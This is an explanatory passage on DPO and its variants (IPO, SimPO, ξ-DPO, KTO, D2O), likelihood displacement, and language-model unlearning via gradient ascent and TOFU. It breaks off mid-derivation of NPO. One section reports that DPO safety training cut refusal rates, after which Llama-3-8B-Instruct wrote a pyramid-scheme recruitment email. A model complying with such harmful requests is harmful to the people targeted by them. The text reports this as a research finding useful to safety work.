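DPO's simplicity mattered more for its adoption than a few points of win rate. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared, many groups outside the big companies were struggling to get RLHF working, and most openly available assistants had received only supervised fine-tuning. Developers didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until autumn 2023, and the models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular. In late 2025, developers were still using it as one stage in training Olmo 3 and, in combination with another loss, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Lambert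 thinks that DPO is a reliable way to get a solid model, but that laboratories with enough engineers can get better results with other methods.

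## What the DPO loss does to probabilities: findings from late 2023 and 2024

While developers were still looking for settings that made DPO work, researchers began examining how its loss affects the probabilities of individual responses. They found that the loss can drive a rejected response's probability to zero whatever the value of β, and that it often lowers the chosen response's probability too.

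### When one response always wins

In the earlier example, 88% of people preferred response C to response A, and the labels of the other 12% stopped DPO from increasing the reward difference between them indefinitely. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first released in October 2023) analyzes the case where everyone prefers the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires the sigmoid of the reward difference to equal 1, which is impossible for any finite difference. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

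In DPO, the difference in log ratios must then be infinite too, which requires the policy to give the rejected response a probability of zero. The KL penalty has no effect at this optimum, however large β is, because scaling an infinite difference doesn't make it finite.

Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A dataset with one label per pair records no disagreement about any pair.

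Azar and colleagues confirmed the result with three possible responses, comparing each pair once, where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to a for every β they tried. They also point out that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, and real datasets contain many responses that appear once and lose.

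In theory, RLHF has the same infinite optimum. In practice, its reward model underfits, partly because developers regularise it, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. But a normal DPO run is short, and each pair's gradient weight shrinks as its gap grows, so training stops long before the gap is infinite. How large the gap gets depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

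### IPO and its finite target

According to Azar and colleagues, the problem arises because RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log odds that people prefer a response, log(q/(1−q)), where q is the probability that they do. Raising q from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log odds, and so does raising it from 98.2% to 99.3%. At 100% the log odds are infinite. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises q itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the gain weighed against the KL penalty is always finite.

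The IPO loss for one pair is a squared error:

loss = ( log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each comparison in both orders. A win counts as 1 and has a target difference of 1/β, while the same comparison in reverse counts as 0 and has a target difference of 0. The loss is lowest halfway between these two targets. If the difference exceeds 1/(2β), the loss rises again and training reduces the difference.

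Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a share p of labels favours A, the difference in log ratios settles at log(p/(1−p))/β under DPO and at (2p−1)/(2β) under IPO. The probability of A after training is then:

| Labels favouring A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
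| 99% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

At β = 5, raising agreement from 99% to 100% increases DPO's probability for the preferred response from 0.71 to 1 but barely changes IPO's. The table also shows that the same β keeps a model much closer to the reference under IPO than under DPO, so a β chosen for one loss can't be reused for the other.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems of this kind. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned IPO and DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and IPO scored 3 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. So the DPO loss does have an infinite optimum, but removing it did not produce better chat models in these experiments.

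*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also doesn't limit how far each response's probability moves from the reference, only how far the ratio between the two probabilities moves.

### How both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss has the same limitation because it depends only on the difference between two log ratios. It can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. In the earlier training example, the log ratios were 4 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, a difference of 6. Log ratios of −6 and −12 have the same difference and, at β = 0.1, the same loss of 0.44. But the chosen response is about 55 times more likely than under the reference model in the first case, and about 400 times less likely in the second.

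The lost probability has to go somewhere. Take the three responses A, B and C again, with β = 1, and suppose the only label in the data is that C beats A. Both of these policies have a loss of 0.13:

| | A (rejected) | B (not in the data) | C (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Policy 1 | 0.177 | 0.300 | 0.523 |
| Policy 2 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.075 |

Policy 2 answers B nine times out of ten, although none of the labels involve B. Azar and colleagues give a similar case in their appendix, where comparisons cover two of three responses and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem that a full set of preferences determines one log-ratio reward still holds, but real data compare only a handful of the vast number of possible responses. This lack of a unique solution is separate from misspecification, in which the network is too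 limited to represent the best policy.

Several groups noticed during 2024 that the probability of chosen responses fell in real DPO runs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (October 2024) named this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log probability of the chosen responses falls even though the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

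### One prompt and one token

Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, response length, the number of training examples or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. They first fine-tuned each model on suitable one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1, repeating this with up to ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

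| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No", but also "Yes" |

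Llama-3-8B's shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless because both are the same word, and a tokenizer treats versions with different capitals or a leading space as separate tokens. The other rows show stranger shifts, such as a model becoming more likely to say "Yes" after it was trained to say "No" rather than "Never".

The full results for OLMo-1B show that this can be temporary. After 5 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 100 the tokens that had gained most were "no" and "No" with a leading space, so the model had returned to the right meaning. The catastrophic phase would matter most if training stopped during it.

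Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO. IPO sets a finite target for the difference between the two terms, but both can still fall. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, though most of the other falls were smaller than under DPO.

### Why similar responses cause it

Razin and colleagues explain how the chosen response's probability can fall, even though the gradient pushes it up, by looking at the last stage of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list of the same length for every token. To score a token, it multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, which gives their inner product. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

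Training on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and take invented lists of (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first entry roughly represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0). Adding this to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but only the score of "Yes" rises. This happens because the two negative words have so much in common that subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" a refusal.

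Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability never falls when there is only one prompt and the hidden embedding is fixed. This is why C's probability rose in the earlier worked example, where every response had its own adjustable score.

For longer responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score predicts displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability during training. It is calculated by summing the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the inner product of the chosen response's sum with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. In a test on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, pairs were ranked by CHES score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more probability the chosen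 responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, predicted almost nothing.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used unsafe prompts from a test set called SORRY-Bench and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A refusal beat a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect:

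| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change. The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, much like "Never" and "No". When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused in both of its original answers but wrote the email after training.

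The experiment used fewer than 400 training prompts and the largest learning rate that kept training stable. A lower learning rate might do less damage. Still, the experiment shows that the loss can fall and the model can order the pairs correctly without learning the intended behaviour.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates in three ways: adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards the chosen responses, using pairs that each contain one refusal and one non-refusal, or keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. Their log probability fell by an average of 46 for Gemma and 28 for Llama, compared with 59 and 48 without filtering. This fall alone therefore does little to predict harm, and which responses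 gain probability matters more.

In ordinary chat training, the outputs that gain probability are usually acceptable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO improves a model's output despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues think the effect is often benign in this setting. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the lost probability can concentrate on outputs the model was already confident in.

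### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, tried a very small change. They multiply the rejected response's log ratio by a factor f slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − f · β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

With f = 0.9, chosen and rejected log ratios of 4 and −2 count as a difference of 5.8, while −6 and −12 count as only 4.8, although the actual difference is 6 in both cases. The same gap therefore counts for less when the probabilities of both responses fall.

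Yang and colleagues prove that, over one update, a lower f helps the chosen response whenever the gradients of the chosen and rejected log probabilities point in similar directions. This was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs for Llama 3-8B. For most pairs, lowering f also reduced the margin between the two responses. A model trained with a higher value, f = 1.05, soon produced unreadable text.

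With f = 0.95, the trained Llama model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so the chosen responses were much more likely than after DPO. This is strong evidence that the method reduces displacement, but weak evidence that it improves answers, since training on the chosen responses alone would also lower perplexity. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, the Llama model got 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. The method scored above DPO at one setting and below it at the next, so these differences are probably at least partly noise.

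Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, link displacement to the KL penalty. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's responses, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Over all possible responses, lowering some probabilities must raise others, so the lowest possible total is zero. But they prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. That penalty is smallest when each of those responses is at about 37% of its reference probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, which is very likely, the optimum cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less.

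Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the model's probabilities equal the reference model's. They report less displacement and performance competitive with DPO's.

No remedy for displacement has become standard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding the pairs that cause it and reports better results from a method that keeps them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

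### SimPO drops the reference model

The gap between implicit reward and probability led Meng and colleagues to a more radical change in May 2024. They found that among training pairs that DPO had ordered correctly by implicit reward, almost half still had a rejected response with the higher average log probability per token. Liu and colleagues' results, described earlier, show the same mismatch. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference, so Meng and colleagues made those probabilities the reward. Their method, simple preference optimization (SimPO), is reference-free, meaning that its loss never divides by a reference model's probabilities:

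reward = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log probability of −120, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log probability of −95. Their averages per token are −1.2 and −1.9, so the chosen response has the higher average even though its total is lower. With β = 2 the rewards are −2.4 and −3.8, and with γ = 1 the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.51. SimNPO, an unlearning method, later adopted the same reward.

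Dividing by length was essential. Without it, a long chosen response starts at a disadvantage, and training compensates by inflating the probability of long sequences. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text, and one Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9. Setting γ to zero lowered the score less, to 16.8. Too large a γ lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses until the output got worse.

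Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods and tuned each of those methods. The scores below are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. For the "Base" rows, they fine-tuned the starting model themselves. For the "Instruct" rows, they started with a publicly released assistant and built the preference pairs from its answers.

| Starting model | Before | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
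| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4 | 11.8 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

Removing the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak GPU memory by about 10%. DPO with stored reference probabilities saves the same amount of memory.

In exchange, SimPO gives up the KL penalty. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. After division by length, this reference adds the same constant to both rewards, and the constants cancel. In the RLHF objective, however, a uniform reference would turn the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness, and Ziegler and colleagues found that such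 a bonus doesn't keep text natural.

According to Meng and colleagues, SimPO therefore depends on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models to keep the model near its starting point. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence after training and saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that, without a penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

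### Later verdicts on SimPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues put SimPO's advantage in doubt. They gave each method the same starting point and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. After this tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse, which suggests that much of the gain in earlier papers came from uneven tuning. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or scores each one separately.

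*ξ-DPO* (May 2026) also criticises SimPO mainly for being hard to tune. SimPO's two settings, β and γ, interact, and the right γ depends on how much the responses in a dataset differ. Fan, Wu and colleagues interpret γ as a stand-in for the missing reference model. A length-normalised version of DPO would replace γ with β times the difference between the reference model's average log probabilities for the two responses. This quantity varies from pair to pair, but SimPO uses one constant for all pairs.

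Their own loss also needs no reference model. Write a_w and a_l for the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method computes

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

and trains m towards a target ξ with a squared error. β cancels from the fraction, and m always lies between −1 and 1. For averages of −1.2 and −1.9, m is 0.7/3.1, or 0.23. Developers choose ξ by computing m for every pair before training and taking a high percentile, the 95th when the responses in each pair are close in quality and the 99.9th when they are further apart.

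Like IPO, ξ-DPO has a finite target, but pairs that have passed the target have almost no effect on training. When Fan and colleagues changed the method so that training pulled these pairs back, one Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 57.5 to 21.7, below the 24.0 it scored before preference training.

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their set-ups. They also plotted rewards during training. Under AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO that adjusts the margin for each pair, the chosen and rejected rewards both fell, while under ξ-DPO the chosen reward rose. Changing the reward as SimPO does is therefore not enough to prevent displacement.

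The same comparison supports SimPO less clearly than Meng and colleagues' did. SimPO beat DPO in all four set-ups after the correction for length, but DPO was slightly ahead in three on raw win rate. Baseline scores also vary between papers. Fan and colleagues report a DPO score of 20.3 using Meng and colleagues' public dataset for Mistral-Instruct, while Meng and colleagues had reported 26.8. This 6.5-point difference is larger than any lead of ξ-DPO over SimPO, or of SimPO over DPO in any of Meng and colleagues' set-ups.

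## Training on unwanted examples alone, before NPO

DPO, IPO and SimPO all learn from pairs of better and worse responses, but for some tasks nobody has a better response to supply. The main example is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set.

### Unlearning and the missing better answer

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, which is everything else. A perfectly unlearned model would behave just like the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set only.

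Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law in the EU and California, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. Language models can recite personal data from their training text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) mentions the chatbot Iruda, whose makers faced a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

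Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would honour a deletion request exactly, but the developer would have to repeat it for every new request. Jang and colleagues estimated that retraining a model with 2.7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as their unlearning method. Practical methods therefore start from the finished model and train it a little further.

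The data for this further training contain unwanted responses but no good ones to replace them. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, point out that harmful responses are cheap to collect, through user reports or by deliberately provoking the model, while good responses usually need paid writers. Good responses are even harder to obtain for private facts, because the right answer to a question about a forgotten person is whatever the retrained model would output, and finding that out requires training it.

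Yao and colleagues settled for a lower standard, in which the model had to stop giving the unwanted answer but could output nonsense instead.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what the model learned there. Jang and colleagues were among the first to apply this to language models. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

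loss = average of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set

This loss, like the unlikelihood loss that Rafailov and colleagues used as a baseline, has no lower bound. Cutting a response's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion, although the model would almost never have given that second response.

The gradient doesn't shrink as the model forgets, either. Take the three responses A, B and C again, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose we want the model to forget A. The derivative of log π_θ(A) with respect to A's score is 1 − π_θ(A). In ordinary training, this factor shrinks as the model learns A, so the updates fade. In gradient ascent, it starts at 0.5 and grows towards 1 as A disappears, so it is largest when the model has already forgotten A. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues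 (2024) attribute the collapse they measured under gradient ascent to this persistent gradient.

One update with a step size of 1 changes the three probabilities to about 0.318, 0.425 and 0.256. B gains more than C only because it was already more likely. The loss does not depend on which of the two the retrained model would make more likely.

Even so, the first results were good. Jang and colleagues took 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised from their training data, and ran gradient ascent until the models predicted them no better than text they had never seen. With 32 passages, the share of tokens that the 2.7-billion-parameter model predicted correctly fell from 93% to 31%, while its average accuracy on nine ordinary benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, got worse by more. Its benchmark average fell from 43.4% to 39.9%,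 and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size tested, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost no damage. The damage also depended on the type of text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of average accuracy after forgetting eight emails and 4.5 points after forgetting eight extracts from patents.

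Stopping early probably explains part of this success, since an unbounded loss does limited harm if training ends as soon as the model has forgotten the unwanted examples. But it isn't always clear when to stop. When Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove harmful answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss on those answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches it answered some harmful prompts with only whitespace, but by then it was also producing nonsense on ordinary questions.

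The usual remedy is to add a term that protects the rest of the model's knowledge. One version, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −(prediction loss on the forget set) + (prediction loss on the retain set)

Another version replaces the second term with a KL divergence, averaged over the next-token predictions on the retain set:

loss = −(prediction loss on the forget set) + KL(π_ref || π_θ) on the retain set

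Here π_ref is the model before forgetting. The arguments of the KL divergence are in the reverse order from RLHF, so the penalty is large when the model stops predicting tokens it used to predict. Yao and colleagues combined a KL term on ordinary text with a third term, which trained the model to answer harmful prompts with randomly chosen, unrelated responses.

None of these additions gives the loss a lower bound. The added terms can't fall below zero, but the forget term can fall without limit and eventually outweigh them. Even so, the July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still describes methods based on gradient ascent and descent as the most direct and widely used.

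### Measuring forgetting with TOFU

Researchers need a case where retraining is practical to compare an unlearned model with the retrained one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) created such a case by having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A simple prompt had first produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, whose book titles often contained "echoes" and "shadows", so the team specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details in advance.

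These authors did not appear in any model's pretraining data. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 200, then set three tasks, forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). "Retraining" here only means repeating the fine-tuning without those authors, which takes little compute.

Their measure of forgetting begins with a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

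truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

Each probability is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. For example, the right answer to a question about the genre that the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.33. A model that was never trained on text about her should favour the right answer less, so its ratio should be closer to 1. Rewording the right answer matters because a model might stop producing the exact sentence from its training data but still give the fact in other words.

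Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers count the forgetting as meaningful when the p-value is above 0.05, because the test then can't reliably tell the two models apart. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task.

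The threshold is easier to pass on tasks with fewer questions. By the test's formula, the p-value falls below 0.05 at a gap of about 0.30 with 40 questions (the 1% task), but at only about 0.10 with 400 questions (the 10% task). A pass on the 1% task is therefore weaker evidence that the models match.

A model that produces gibberish can also pass the forget-quality test, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues therefore always report forget quality alongside model utility. Utility combines three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a score based on the truth ratio. They apply each measure to the retain set, to questions about real authors and to general facts about the world, then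 take the harmonic mean of the nine results. A single low score lowers this mean sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the KL version all did badly on these measures. On the 1% task, utility barely changed, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even where the team doubled the training from five epochs to ten. On the 5% task, some models reached high forget quality but lost much of their utility. On the 10% task, neither gradient ascent nor its variants could make the model forget the authors and still leave it usable. After two epochs of the KL version, Llama-2-7B answered a question about one author's future plans with a sentence that ended "running running running".

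Gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues took from *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022), did better than plain gradient ascent, so the retain set helped. But as Llama-2-7B forgot 10 invented authors by gradient difference, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about world facts hardly changed. Knowledge seems to be harder to protect the closer it is to the forget set.

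*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. TOFU is easier than the real problem because the model learned the facts only in a short fine-tuning run and the developer has the exact forget and retain sets. The failures of early methods on TOFU are therefore more informative than the successes of later ones.

### Training towards "I don't know"

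If the better answer is missing, a developer can also make one up. Maini and colleagues paired every question in the forget set with one of 100 stock refusals, such as "I'm not sure" or "That's outside my area of expertise", and minimised

loss = (prediction loss on the retain set) + (prediction loss on the refusals)

Both terms are ordinary prediction losses, which can't fall below zero, so they don't push the model to diverge. But this method failed on TOFU too. The model's utility dropped sharply at first and then recovered, while its forget quality rose and then decayed, as if one term dominated training first and then the other.

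The loss doesn't contain the answer to be forgotten, so a model can learn to open with a refusal while still assigning the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. The truth ratio detects this. The retrained model also wouldn't necessarily have produced a refusal.

An invented refusal can also serve as the preferred response to pair with an unwanted one, which makes ordinary DPO possible. Maini and colleagues tried the original DPO loss and found it unstable and difficult to optimise, though they give no figures.

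Other researchers have invented answers with more content. Yao and colleagues describe an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter by training it on answers a model might give if it had never read the books. They object that the trained model may call Harry Potter an actor or a writer, and they think giving no answer is better than giving a false one.

### KTO scores one response at a time

In February 2024, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a preference training loss that needs only a label of good or bad for each response, like a thumbs up or down from a user, rather than pairs of responses. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

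In DPO, each response's reference point is in effect the other response in its pair. KTO replaces it with z₀, the KL divergence of the model from the reference model. With r as the log ratio of the response being scored, the losses are:

loss for a good response = λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

loss for a bad response = λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U balance desirable and undesirable examples. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1 and z₀ = 2, a desirable response with a log ratio of 4 has a loss of 0.45, and an undesirable response with a log ratio of −2 has a loss of 0.40.

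If the model raises the probability of good responses in a crude way that also moves it far from the reference model, the reference point z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. It uses zero if the average is negative, and treats the result as a constant during training.

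Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the loss for a bad response stays between 0 and λ_U. The slope of the sigmoid is steepest when r equals z₀ and fades in both directions, so the model stops learning from a bad response once its probability is low enough. The model also learns little from a bad response when r is far above z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps with mislabelled examples, but concede that it could also make the model ignore correct but difficult examples.

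KTO matched or outperformed DPO in most tests, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5 on a set of school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. It still scored 50.0 when KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved the data.

Changing the shape of the loss did more harm. Replacing the sigmoid with the log-sigmoid that DPO uses lowered the mathematics score to 42.5. Removing the sigmoid makes the loss for a bad response proportional to its log ratio, which amounts to gradient ascent on the bad responses. This lowered the mathematics score to 42.0 and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 6.1. These results are good evidence that a loss on bad examples needs to level off, even when good examples are included.

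Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded 90% of the good responses when training Llama-7B with KTO and still beat DPO. They compensated by giving each remaining good response about 13 times the weight of a bad one. So KTO can work without pairs and with very few good examples, but these experiments always kept some good examples.

### D2O and the loss without a positive term

Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), first released in March 2024, uses human labels only for bad responses. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, argue that the "good" half of safety datasets is unreliable, since many preferred responses are themselves toxic and barely less harmful than the rejected ones. Their loss keeps the structure of DPO but replaces the chosen response with K responses that the model wrote itself:

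loss = −log σ( (β/K) Σᵢ log [π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x)] − α log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The sum runs over the model's own responses y₁ to y_K, and α is the weight on the rejected response. The full method allows different reference models for the two terms, but the experiments used the original model for both, with K = 11 and α = β = 0.1. Averaging over 11 samples limits the effect of any one bad sample.

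Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, on about 14,000 prompts. They scored harmfulness and helpfulness with reward models, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the original Alpaca's. One of their ablations simply dropped the positive term, which leaves

loss = log( 1 + [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]^β )

| Training method | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
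|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D2O without the positive term | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

(A win rate below 50% doesn't mean that a model got worse, because many comparisons were ties. D2O without moral instructions won only 21.8% of its comparisons but won or tied 80.2%.)

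The ablation did far worse than the full method, and Duan and colleagues present it as a failure, an instance of what they call catastrophic unlearning. But it did about as well as DPO, which had human-labelled good responses to learn from, and it reduced harmfulness much more than gradient ascent did, with some loss of helpfulness.

D2O also depends on good examples more than its description suggests. The model was instructed to behave morally when generating its own responses, and without those instructions, almost all of the improvement in harmfulness disappeared. The model could already give harmless answers when prompted to. The method is poorly suited to unlearning a fact, because the model's own answers are likely to contain the fact it is supposed to forget.

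The loss in the ablation needs only the unwanted response and the reference model. Apart from a constant factor, it is the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed for unlearning in April 2024 and called NPO.

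## How NPO is derived from DPO

Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that needs only the unwanted text, as gradient ascent does, but that doesn't wreck the model. They observed that an example in the forget set is like a preference pair with a rejected response y but no chosen one, so they dropped the chosen response's term from the DPO loss.

### Deleting the chosen response

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ of a difference, β times the chosen response's log ratio minus β times the rejected one's. Write R for the log ratio of the response to forget:

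R = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

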